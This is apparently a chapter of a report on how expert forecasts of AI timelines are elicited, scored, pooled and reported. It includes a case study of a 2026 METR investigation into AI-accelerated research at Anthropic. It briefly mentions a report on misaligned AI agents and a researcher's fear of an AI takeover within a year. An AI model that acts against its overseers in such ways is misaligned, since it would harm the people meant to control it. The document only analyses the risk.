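A broad distribution can be a way to avoid looking at the evidence. Someone who copies a wide curve from other experts may not know why it is wide or what should narrow it, and so can't say whether a striking new result from METR should change it. Equally wide distributions can also put different probabilities on the next few years. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving in the next five years, but another forecaster with an equally wide 80% interval could give it twice that chance.

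Blending causes a different problem when experts do it before they publish. Suppose three forecasters study AGI separately and put its chance of arriving by 2035 at 20%, 20% and 80%. The third has seen evidence that the others missed. A reader who averages the three forecasts gets 40%. Now suppose the third forecaster hears the other two first and modestly publishes the average of all three, 40%. The reader now averages 20%, 20% and 40% and gets 27%, so the evidence that only the third forecaster had loses most of its influence.

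If all three blend their views before publishing, each reports 40%. The reader then sees perfect agreement and can't tell that anyone thought 80%.

The standard remedy is to report both the forecaster's own reading of the evidence, before any adjustment for what others think, and the final view after that adjustment. The third forecaster would write "80% on my own reading, 40% all things considered". People who combine forecasts can use the 80%, and people who want to know what she would bet on can use the 40%. The separation is never perfect, because nobody studies AI without absorbing other people's opinions, but even a rough version preserves information that would be lost if she reported only the final number.

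### Whose opinion deserves more weight

Most readers can't evaluate the models themselves, so they have to decide whom to trust. The usual advice is to follow the consensus of the relevant field, but Karnofsky argued in 2021 that no established field of experts studies when transformative AI will arrive. He gave three reasons not to wait for one. Transformative AI might arrive first. Serious critics may not bother to look for flaws in an idea until more people take it seriously. And if everyone ignored ideas that lacked a consensus, it is hard to see how even a true new idea could gain acceptance.

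Karnofsky himself had specialists check the parts they understood. Open Philanthropy asked machine-learning researchers to review its estimate of the computing power needed for advanced AI, and economists to review its work on explosive growth. This is a sensible substitute for a field of experts on AI timelines, but a report can pass every review and still combine the parts badly.

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 past predictions of when AI would match humans. Over a third put AI 15 to 25 years in the future, which is a reason for suspicion because it suggests that many people chose a comfortable distance instead of deriving a date. The paper is poor evidence that expertise makes little difference, though people still cite it for that. It reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, but AI Impacts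 later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

More recently, experts have tended to underestimate AI progress. In the persuasion tournament, experts gave the AI results that occurred an average probability of about 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel may be repeating the mistake. In spring 2026, its median expert did not expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success until 2030. If Naam's rough estimate from METR's results is right, OpenAI's AI had passed that milestone by autumn, at least on the kind of task METR tests.

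Experts' answers can also conflict. 80,000 Hours notes that the median respondent in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave AI only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. Yet the survey's combined forecast was a 10% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2027. AI Impacts put these questions to different groups and combined the answers differently, but someone who defers to AI researchers would still struggle to know which number to adopt.

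A reader who relies on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel has some reason to move its 2050 median earlier and to widen the range around it. The size of the correction is unclear because all these misses concern benchmarks. A panel could predict benchmark results years too late and still be right that AI will take decades to match strong professionals in every office job.

Deferring to forecasters with better track records doesn't resolve the disagreement, because their forecasts differ too. Superforecasters surveyed in 2022 gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048, but 80,000 Hours points out that some of their predictions about the growth of computing power have already proved wrong. A year later Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters, gave about 28% by 2030, using the same definition. The release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts may explain part of the gap. Samotsvety's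 members had also studied AI much more closely, but they may share the selection bias of other dedicated AI forecasters.

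## How forecasters combine and report a wide spread

Most readers see expert forecasts only after an organisation has asked many people for a date or a probability and reduced their answers to a few numbers. Depending on how it does this, the same opinions can look like rough agreement or a deep split.

### What a usable forecast contains

Forecasters largely agree on good practice. They should ask a resolvable question, one whose answer everyone will later be able to recognise. They should also give a full distribution, write down their reasons, accept a score once the answer is known, and update often. Other fields have similar rules. For example, the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, written for its scientists, requires a well-defined question, a review of the evidence and a record of the experts' reasoning.

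Words such as "likely" are a poor substitute for numbers. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, the engineer Granger Morgan describes asking senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency what probabilities they attached to such words. The lowest probability that an adviser counted as "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000 across the group.

The order of the questions also matters, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Morgan imagines asking a colleague for the longest time a drive to the airport could take, and the colleague says 45 minutes. Morgan then asks whether it has ever taken longer. The colleague remembers missing a flight after a 60-minute drive and raises the maximum to 65. Morgan asks for the best estimate last. An interviewer could ask about AGI in the same way, starting with the earliest and latest dates the expert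 can imagine.

Even careful people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Morgan found this across 21 studies with a total of more than 10,000 questions. For over two decades, physicists' recommended range for the speed of light excluded the value they accept now.

A written reason is most useful when a reader can change one part of it and see how the forecast changes. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published a simple forecast of when an automated coder would arrive, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo thought AI made them twice as fast. He expected the speed-up factor minus 1 to double every 5 months, and an automated coder to correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. A reader who prefers a doubling time of 3.5 months gets about 15 months, or November 2027.

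The update also explains why Kokotajlo chose 5 months. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested about 3.5 months, but he partly deferred to two researchers who thought the speed-up was growing more slowly. Readers can therefore separate his own reading of the evidence from his adjustment for other people's opinions.

### Scoring a forecast

The most common score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

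The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If someone believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, their expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* = *q*.

Scoring a forecast by its distance from the outcome, without squaring that distance, would reward exaggeration. The table shows the expected score under each rule for a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely.

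| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected unsquared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the unsquared rule, this forecaster should claim to be certain.

The superforecasters in the persuasion tournament gave AI only a 2.3% chance of its gold-medal result in mathematics and scored 0.95 on that question, worse than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing would have scored by saying 50%. One bad score proves little, since a calibrated forecaster who gives events a 2.3% chance will see about one in 43 of them happen. Scores become informative when there are many questions and the answers don't all depend on the same few AI models.

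Nobody can score a forecast of AGI by 2050 for many years, so forecasters use questions that resolve sooner as a substitute. This helps only if skill at those questions carries over to the distant one.

### How much of the uncertainty is disagreement

The simplest way to combine several distributions is to average them, giving each expert the same weight in every year. Ord writes in his essay for Forethought that readers could do a lot worse than adopt such an average of the forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil.

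The variance of the mixture is exactly the sum of two parts, one from the experts' own uncertainty and one from their disagreement. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.

Pooled variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Suppose three experts' forecasts for AGI have means of 5, 15 and 25 years from now and standard deviations of 3, 6 and 9 years. Their variances are 9, 36 and 81, which average 42. The variance of their means is (10² + 0² + 10²) ÷ 3 = 66.7. The pooled variance is the sum of these two figures, 108.7, and disagreement between the experts accounts for 61% of it. If the experts agreed on a mean but kept their individual standard deviations, the pooled standard deviation would fall from 10.4 years to 6.5.

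A published median alone doesn't show any of this. The median of the three experts' dates is 15 years away, but it would also be 15 if all three agreed. Karger and colleagues avoided the problem by reporting the two parts separately.

A shaded band on a chart can hide disagreement between forecasters. The blog post *How fast is AI going to develop?* reproduces a chart of growth forecasts from a 2026 survey of economists, AI specialists and others. Its shaded areas run from the median of respondents' 10th percentiles to the median of their 90th percentiles. This shows a typical respondent's uncertainty but leaves out most of the disagreement between respondents. If the three AGI forecasts above follow bell curves, a band drawn this way runs from 7 to 23 years, while the 80% interval of their mixture runs from about 3 to 30.

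Disagreement can also help predict how far off a forecast will be, though it may reflect the difficulty of the question more than the skill of the forecasters. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) studied a council of AI models that forecast market prices. The council's average error was 10.3 percentage points where its members disagreed least and 21.1 where they disagreed most. A rule that always predicted no change had nearly the same errors, 9.9 and 21.2 points. The models mostly disagreed about prices that were about to move a lot. A wide spread of AI timelines may likewise reflect a hard question, and a narrower spread would not prove that forecasters had improved.

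### Three ways to pool probabilities

Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 5%, 20% and 60%. The mean is 28% and the median is 20%. A third method averages the logarithms of the odds, called log-odds. The odds here are 1/19, 1/4 and 3/2. Averaging their logarithms and converting back to odds gives the cube root of their product, 0.27, which corresponds to a probability of 21%.

The rules differ more when one expert is extreme.

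| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 20%, 60% | 28% | 20% | 21% |
| 5%, 20%, 95% | 40% | 20% | 39% |
| 0.01%, 20%, 60% | 27% | 20% | 3% |

The median doesn't change when the expert with the highest forecast raises it from 60% to 95%. That is useful if she misread the question but harmful if she discovered something. The log-odds average is very sensitive to forecasts near 0% or 100%, and a single forecast of exactly 0% makes the pooled probability 0%. This may be reasonable if the person has proof, but people often write 0% when they mean "very unlikely". One tiny probability never affects the mean this much.

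*AIA Forecaster* (2025) compared the median with the mean on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions used to test both people and AI. The median was only slightly better for superforecasters (0.1110 against 0.1123, where lower is better) but clearly better for the general public (0.1450 against 0.1586). One plausible reason is that public surveys contain more careless answers, which have little effect on the median. That is a good argument for using the median in large surveys, but a weaker one for a panel of three specialists, where the outlier may be the only person with a different model.

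### When to push the pooled figure further

Some forecasters extremise the pooled figure, which means pushing it away from 50%. One way is to double the average log-odds, which squares the odds. In the first example, this lowers the odds from 0.27 to 0.073 and the probability from 21% to 7%.

This can be right when the experts hold different evidence. Suppose all three started at 50% and then saw independent evidence that took them to 5%, 20% and 60%. As with Carla and David, we combine their evidence by multiplying the odds. The result is 1/19 × 1/4 × 3/2, or about 0.02, a probability of about 2%. The log-odds average takes the cube root of this product, so it counts three pieces of evidence as if they were one. Doubling corrects part of the error.

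If the three had read the same papers and judged them differently, extremising would count the same evidence more than once, and 7% would be overconfident.

Extremising away from 50% also assumes that 50% was the right starting point. If the experts had all started at 5%, the one who still says 5% would have learned nothing, while the others would have seen evidence that AGI was coming. Multiplying together the strength of each expert's evidence would give a combined forecast of 88%. The same three forecasts could support 2%, 21% or 88%, depending on how the experts reached them. AI forecasters share much of their evidence and disagree about starting points, so there is little reason to extremise their timelines.

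### What averaging guarantees

Averaging does have one mathematical guarantee. The social scientist Scott Page popularised it as the diversity prediction theorem:

Squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their forecasts

Suppose the three experts forecast AGI in 5, 15 and 25 years, and it arrives in 12. Their squared errors are 49, 9 and 169, which average 75.7. The variance of their forecasts is 66.7. The difference, 9, is the squared error of the mean forecast, which is 15 years and misses by 3. The same formula holds for probabilities and Brier scores, so the mean forecast never scores worse than the experts do on average.

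The theorem doesn't guarantee that the average is close to the truth or more accurate than the best expert. If AGI takes 40 years, the average forecast of 15 years is off by 25, while the best expert, who said 25 years, is off by only 15.

More disagreement doesn't necessarily make a group more accurate. Suppose AGI takes 12 years and the third expert says 45 instead of 25. The variance rises from 66.7 to 289, but the average forecast rises from 15 years to about 22, so its error grows from 3 years to almost 10. A new forecast improves the average only if it raises the variance by more than it raises the experts' average squared error, and nobody can check that until the answer is known.

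### The case for showing separate views

David Keith's *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996) and Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) argue against pooling judgments when experts have different ideas of how the world works. Both favor showing the separate views instead, because the combined distribution may not represent what anyone believes.

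A simple model of AI progress shows how pooling experts' estimates can mislead. Suppose the time to AGI equals the amount of research still needed divided by the speed of research. One expert thinks 10 units of research remain and that AI will help researchers do 5 a year, so AGI is 2 years away. Another thinks 60 units remain and that researchers will do 2 a year, so AGI is 30 years away. If an analyst averages the inputs, 35 units remain at 3.5 a year, and AGI is 10 years away. Neither expert believes this, and the average of their own answers is 16 years. Morgan warns that analysts should never pool experts' distributions before feeding them into a non-linear model, such as this one.

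Pooling also makes the result depend on which experts are chosen. Morgan chooses experts to cover every major school of thought, not in proportion to how many people belong to each. If he chose three people who expect an intelligence explosion and one who doesn't, an equal-weight average of their forecasts would mostly reflect that choice.

*Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, treats large differences between experts as potentially useful because they may reveal different schools of thought. It suggests working out the consequences of each view separately.

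The AI Futures Project publishes its staff's forecasts as separate distributions. These were their August 2026 forecasts for an automated coder, assuming companies go as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
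| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' medians are only about two years apart, but their 90% dates are 40 years apart. All three think an automated coder could arrive very soon. They disagree much more about how late it could arrive, and a pooled median would not show that.

The strongest argument for pooling is that readers who see only separate forecasts will combine them anyway, probably by trusting whoever they already agreed with. An explicit average at least has known weights. It therefore makes sense to publish the separate distributions first, followed by the pooled one and the rule that produced it.

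### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Equal weights seem wasteful if some experts judge uncertainty much better than others. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method, which he called the Classical Model, for measuring this. Cooke (2007) starts from the view that experts facing real uncertainty will usually disagree, and that the way to make them agree is the scientific method itself. He treats their judgments as data to test:

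1. An analyst writes test questions about the experts' field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't.
2. For each test question and each real question, the experts give a value they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a median, and a value with a 5% chance of being too low.
3. The analyst counts how often the true answers fall into each of the four ranges that these values create. For a calibrated expert, the shares should be about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
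4. The analyst calculates the chance that a calibrated expert would miss these shares by at least as much through bad luck. This is the expert's statistical accuracy.
5. The analyst also scores how informative the expert is, with narrower ranges scoring higher.
6. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Anyone whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff gets no weight.
7. The analyst uses the weights to average the experts' distributions for the real questions.

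For the fourth step, the analyst adds up *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the four ranges, where *s* is the observed share of answers in a range and *p* is the expected share. The analyst then multiplies the total by 2*N*, where *N* is the number of test questions, and uses a chi-squared table to convert the result into a probability. Suppose one expert's 20 answers fall 1, 8, 9 and 2 times into the four ranges, close to the ideal of 1, 9, 9 and 1. Her statistical accuracy is about 0.83. An overconfident colleague's answers fall 5 times into each range, and his statistical accuracy is about 0.00014. Even if his ranges were several times more informative, he would have almost no influence.

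Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that scientists used this method throughout the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. Across 49 studies, they found that weighting experts by their performance predicted better than weighting them equally.

Testing the method on the same questions that set the weights would make it look more accurate than it is. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* describes a stricter check, in which analysts use some of the test questions to set the weights and then see how well the weighted forecast does on the others.

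Critics doubt that test questions measure the relevant expertise, and this is a serious problem for AI timelines. Questions about next year's benchmark scores are easy to write, but forecasters who answer them well may have no special insight into whether AI can keep accelerating its own development. In the persuasion tournament, short-term accuracy did not show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

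### The seismic-hazard procedure

Engineers who design nuclear plants face a similar problem with rare earthquakes. In the 1980s, two large studies of earthquake hazard in the eastern United States produced very different estimates for the same sites. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) investigated and traced much of the difference to how the studies had collected and combined expert opinion. In 1997 it published a procedure with four levels of effort. The most demanding works roughly as follows:

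1. The organisers appoint a panel of expert evaluators, a small team to run the process and independent reviewers who watch from the start.
2. At a first workshop, specialists present the available data, so that every evaluator works from the same evidence.
3. At a second workshop, supporters of rival models defend them and question one another.
4. Each evaluator then gives a weight to every credible model, including models the evaluator has argued against elsewhere.
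5. At a third workshop, the team shows what hazard each set of weights implies and which disagreements make a difference. The evaluators can then revise their weights.
6. The team combines the results and documents the reasons, and the reviewers check that it followed the procedure.

The final distribution should represent what the wider community of specialists would think if they had studied the same evidence. It can stay wide, because the evaluators don't have to agree.

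The fourth step would be especially useful for AI timelines. Kokotajlo and Narayanan have both published detailed reasons for their own views, but readers would learn more if they could also see how much probability each gives to the other's model. The main drawback is that a full study can take several years, which is acceptable for geology but far too slow for a field in which a leading group changed its forecast substantially between August and November.

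### The climate panel's ratings

The IPCC often describes the quality of the evidence as well as, or instead of, giving a probability. Under guidance it adopted in 2010, authors take these steps for each important finding:

1. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency.
2. They rate the agreement among studies and experts as low, medium or high.
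3. They combine the two into a level of confidence, from very low to very high.
4. If they can justify a probability, they give a number or a word with a fixed meaning. "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66%, which avoids the confusion Morgan found.

Rating evidence and agreement separately keeps readers from mistaking one for the other. If every forecaster copied a well-known date, their forecasts would rate as high agreement with limited evidence on the IPCC's scale. The claim that METR's time horizons have grown quickly would probably rate as robust evidence with high agreement. A claim that AGI will arrive by 2035 would rate as limited evidence with low agreement.

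The ratings are still judgments, and authors may differ over where "limited" ends and "medium" begins. The ratings also can't replace probabilities, because two events can both be rated low confidence even when one is much more likely than the other.

### Two ways of reporting AI progress to 2030

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports the spread in words. It finds "little expert consensus" about how AI capabilities will develop through 2030 and describes four scenarios developed with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

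| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does many tasks that take people hours, but is unreliable and needs close support | Passenger aircraft speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can use a computer and remember relevant facts | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Does many professional computer tasks that take people a month, with high-level direction | Five decades of steady growth in computing power |
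| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | The rapid improvement of DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The report calls all four scenarios plausible but gives none of them a probability. It clearly explains what could cause each one, such as a shortage of data or AI that speeds up AI research. Without probabilities, readers can't tell whether acceleration is considered 5% or 40% likely, and nobody will be able to score the scenarios for accuracy in 2030.

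One practical reason for this caution is that the report aims to give governments a shared assessment without recommending policies, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. But the panel gave only technical feedback and didn't endorse the text, so the scenarios don't show how much its members agreed.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panelists every month, collecting numerical forecasts and the reasons for them. It designs many of its questions so that the answers can later be checked against events. The Safety Report includes some of these forecasts, such as a median prediction that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers AI's effect on its own development, so its questions test one of the mechanisms behind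 the forecast dates.

The institute also publishes the spread of its panelists' answers. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The highest tenth of experts gave 95% or more, and the lowest tenth gave 10% or less. A reader who sees only the median might think the whole field is mildly optimistic.

Frequent surveys also stay more current. The Safety Report, which used evidence from before December 2025, calculated that if the trend continued, AI would complete software tasks lasting several hours with an 80% success rate by 2027. Naam's estimates from METR's results suggest that AI had reached this point by autumn 2026.

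The institute could easily combine the two approaches by asking each panelist for a probability for each of the OECD's four scenarios and publishing the full range of answers with the reasons. Its earlier question about 2030, which asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario, was easier to score but easy to misread.

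## Signs that disagreement has become a problem

How experts reached their forecasts is a better guide to whether something has gone wrong than how far apart the forecasts are. Two careful people who start from different base rates can disagree by twenty years, and so can two people who are both far too sure of themselves. More useful questions are whether the experts allow for enough uncertainty, whether they can see the same evidence, whether they copied one another, what they gain from a particular answer, and whether they would notice being wrong. A bad sign on any of these points can still have an innocent explanation.

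### Intervals that don't overlap

Disagreement can reveal overconfidence before anyone knows the answers. Suppose two calibrated forecasters give 80% intervals for many different quantities. Each misses the answer on 20% of the questions, so one or both miss on at most 40%. On the rest, both intervals contain the answer and therefore overlap. If, over many questions, two people's 80% intervals fail to overlap well over 40% of the time, at least one of them is overconfident.

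The limit is always twice the miss rate, so the test is stricter for 90% intervals, where the limit is 20%. With 50% intervals the limit is 100%, so the test is useless, since two calibrated people's intervals could fail to overlap every time. The test doesn't work on the Forecasting Research Institute's published range for AGI because that range is a 50% interval.

If two forecasters' 80% intervals don't overlap on a single question, that is weak evidence that either is miscalibrated, because a calibrated forecaster still misses one time in five. With 20 independent questions, two calibrated forecasters' intervals would have less than a 0.2% chance of failing to overlap on 15 or more. But questions about AI are rarely independent. If one forecaster expects models to improve quickly and the other doesn't, that one disagreement may keep their intervals from overlapping on twenty benchmarks.

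The best-known AI timelines pass the test easily. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August intervals for an automated coder overlapped by almost three years, and the leading estimates from 2023 all had very wide intervals. The AI Impacts survey looks worse, because its answers on full automation clustered near zero and near certainty. The respondents in one of those clusters will have given almost no chance to what actually happens, though some respondents may have understood "full automation" differently.

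A forecaster can lose more credibility on a single question if the forecast was extreme. Suppose a sceptic gives AGI a 0.1% chance of arriving by 2032, a rival gives it 10%, and it arrives. Anyone who had trusted the two equally should now think the rival's view of AI is a hundred times as likely to be the better one.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Disagreement can also persist because some people hold evidence that others can't examine. METR's report of 5 November 2026 is the most important recent case, since it changed many forecasts while the public could see only part of its evidence.

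Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones. They investigated whether the company's progress had sped up, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon stop it. According to METR's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, the data they saw included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, the amount of code written, and spending on AI agents. The researchers also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

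METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

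The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this number was very uncertain. Staff told them that AI mostly assisted human researchers and seldom contributed on its own. The researchers saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but they had changed their minds about bottlenecks several times during the project and were not confident in this.

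METR listed reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If a normal rate would have been 1.3 times as high, the acceleration is a factor of about 1.5 instead of 2. But progress could speed up further as Anthropic automates more of its research.

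Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of several bottlenecks. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, gave two reasons for the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster and so increase the risks METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but thought Anthropic had made the right decision. He also promised that the company would publish its own analysis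 within weeks.

The reason for the redactions is plausible, because a detailed account of what speeds up research would be very useful to a competitor. But they cover the evidence that matters most for timelines. Outsiders can see that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen faster, but they need to know about the bottlenecks to judge whether this will continue.

Companies don't always redact this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The report was about the danger of misaligned agents, though, so it probably touched on fewer trade secrets.

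When people can't see the evidence, a disagreement about AI can turn into a disagreement about whom to trust. Suppose two readers both start with a 30% chance that AI is greatly speeding up Anthropic's research. Nadia thinks METR would reach this conclusion 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so METR's report multiplies her odds by 9 and raises her estimate to 79%. Omar accepts the 90% figure but thinks that researchers who already worry about AI would reach the same conclusion 60% of the time even if it were false. His odds rise by only half, which brings his estimate to 39%. They could settle much of this by reading the report's redacted pages, but neither has access to them. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

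### How forecasters and critics reacted

When Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to 2027, mainly because of the report, they calculated that the speedup in progress from AI was already five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

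These reactions are based on the middle of a wide range for the total acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, its part is 2^0.8, or 1.74, close to the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. If the total acceleration were 1.3 or 3 instead, AI's part would be about 1.2 or 2.4. The lower figure is close to what some outsiders believed earlier. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI sped up progress at AI companies by a factor of around 1.15 to 1.2 overall, even though engineers worked 1.6 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research, and AI progress also depends on computing power and data.

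Critics mostly objected that they could check so little. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of the intelligence explosion who thought the report was missing too much. Cotra, who now works at METR and found the results alarming, agreed that the debate most urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

Later in November OpenAI published richer data about its own research. On a measure similar to METR's main one, its rate of progress had increased only slightly, although its staff found AI very valuable and many used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it per day. Both results could be right, because Anthropic may use AI better or may have started from an unusually slow period. But OpenAI's result is a good reason not to apply METR's estimate to the whole industry.

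### Forecasts that move together

A group of forecasters contains less information than its size suggests if its members tend to be wrong in the same way. For *n* equally good forecasters whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, the average is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

Effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Twenty forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.9 independent forecasters (20 ÷ 10.5). If each forecaster is typically off by 10 years, the average of 20 independent forecasts would typically be off by 2.2 years. With a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by 7.2 years, and adding more forecasters hardly helps.

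| Correlation between errors | 5 forecasters | 20 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Nobody can calculate the errors in AGI forecasts yet, so their correlation is unknown, but it is unlikely to be small. On all four AI questions in the persuasion tournament, experts and superforecasters both gave what happened less than a 50% chance.

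Errors can be correlated because people copy one another or because they rely on the same evidence. Copying is worse because a copied opinion adds nothing, while several people who study the same report may catch one another's mistakes. The forecasts of November 2026 moved together within about two weeks, probably for both reasons.

There is good evidence that people were responding to METR's findings. Lifland and colleagues published their calculations, and Mowshowitz and others who read the same report still reached different conclusions.

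But much of the information was already public. Mowshowitz points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Opus 5.5. The documentation for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave about 1.7. METR's 1.9 was higher because it included unreleased models. Mowshowitz had already taken the companies' statements seriously and made only minor changes in November. He thinks many of the others were correcting an earlier failure to update.

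That failure may have been reasonable. A company about to sell shares might claim fast progress whether or not it was making any, so its claims are weak evidence. The same number is more convincing from people who don't own the shares. Waiting for METR's results is different from copying the opinions of people close to METR, though the two can be hard to tell apart from outside.

OpenAI's data offer a way to distinguish forecasters who responded to METR's measurement from those who followed the crowd. A similar measurement at OpenAI showed little acceleration, so forecasters who moved their timelines earlier because of METR's result should now move them at least slightly later, while those who followed the crowd will probably wait until others do.

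Opinion about AI timelines has shifted before. Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded a video about why so many experts had longer timelines than a year earlier, but opinion was already shifting again by the time he published it. He also describes how the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and praised them as powerful tools two months later. Karpathy may have changed his mind because the agents had improved.

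Bayes' rule limits how much a forecaster's probability should move. From a starting probability of *p*, the squares of all later changes should add up to no more than *p*(1 − *p*) on average. For a start of 50%, that is 0.25. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 20%, up to 60%, down to 30% and up to 80% totals 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.59. This can happen once by chance, but someone whose totals are this high on question after question is overreacting to news or following fashion. The test requires forecasters to keep publishing a probability for the same event, such as AGI by the end of 2030, but most publish a new median instead.

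Agreement can also be a warning sign. If most forecasters settled next year on 2027 or 2028, readers might take this as confirmation, but many of the forecasts would depend on METR's estimate for one company, Anthropic. The supporting methods are less independent than they look. Lifland and colleagues used the speed-ups that staff report, and they got late 2027 by extrapolating how much of its research Anthropic says it has automated. If Anthropic is unusual in some way, all these methods could be wrong at once. It would help if forecasters also published the date they would give without any data from Anthropic.

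### Forecasts that follow employers, funding or reputation

People's forecasts may follow their interests without anyone lying. A company that needs investors may hire people who believe in fast progress, promote the most enthusiastic and surround them with colleagues who agree. Someone whose career depends on AI being overrated is under similar pressure to predict slow progress.

Almost any forecast serves some interest. Anthropic was preparing for a public share offering in November that could be the largest ever, so it had a reason to make its progress look fast. But Cotra thought METR's findings meant that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, which no company would want to announce, so it also had a reason to make its progress look slow. Because incentives can point in both directions, an accusation of bias is more convincing if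 the accuser says in advance which way the bias should push the forecast.

In this case Anthropic seems to have understated its progress. It wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast, although it had become less confident of this (Benzinga, 2026). METR, which also read a private version and other internal data, concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This counts against the idea that the company was exaggerating its progress for investors.

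METR has interests as well. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. A nonprofit may hesitate to offend a company that it can investigate only with the company's permission. One co-author of the November report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, and METR now requires anyone in that position to step aside. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The circle is small, and Cotra and Christiano, two of the people most alarmed in November, are married to each other.

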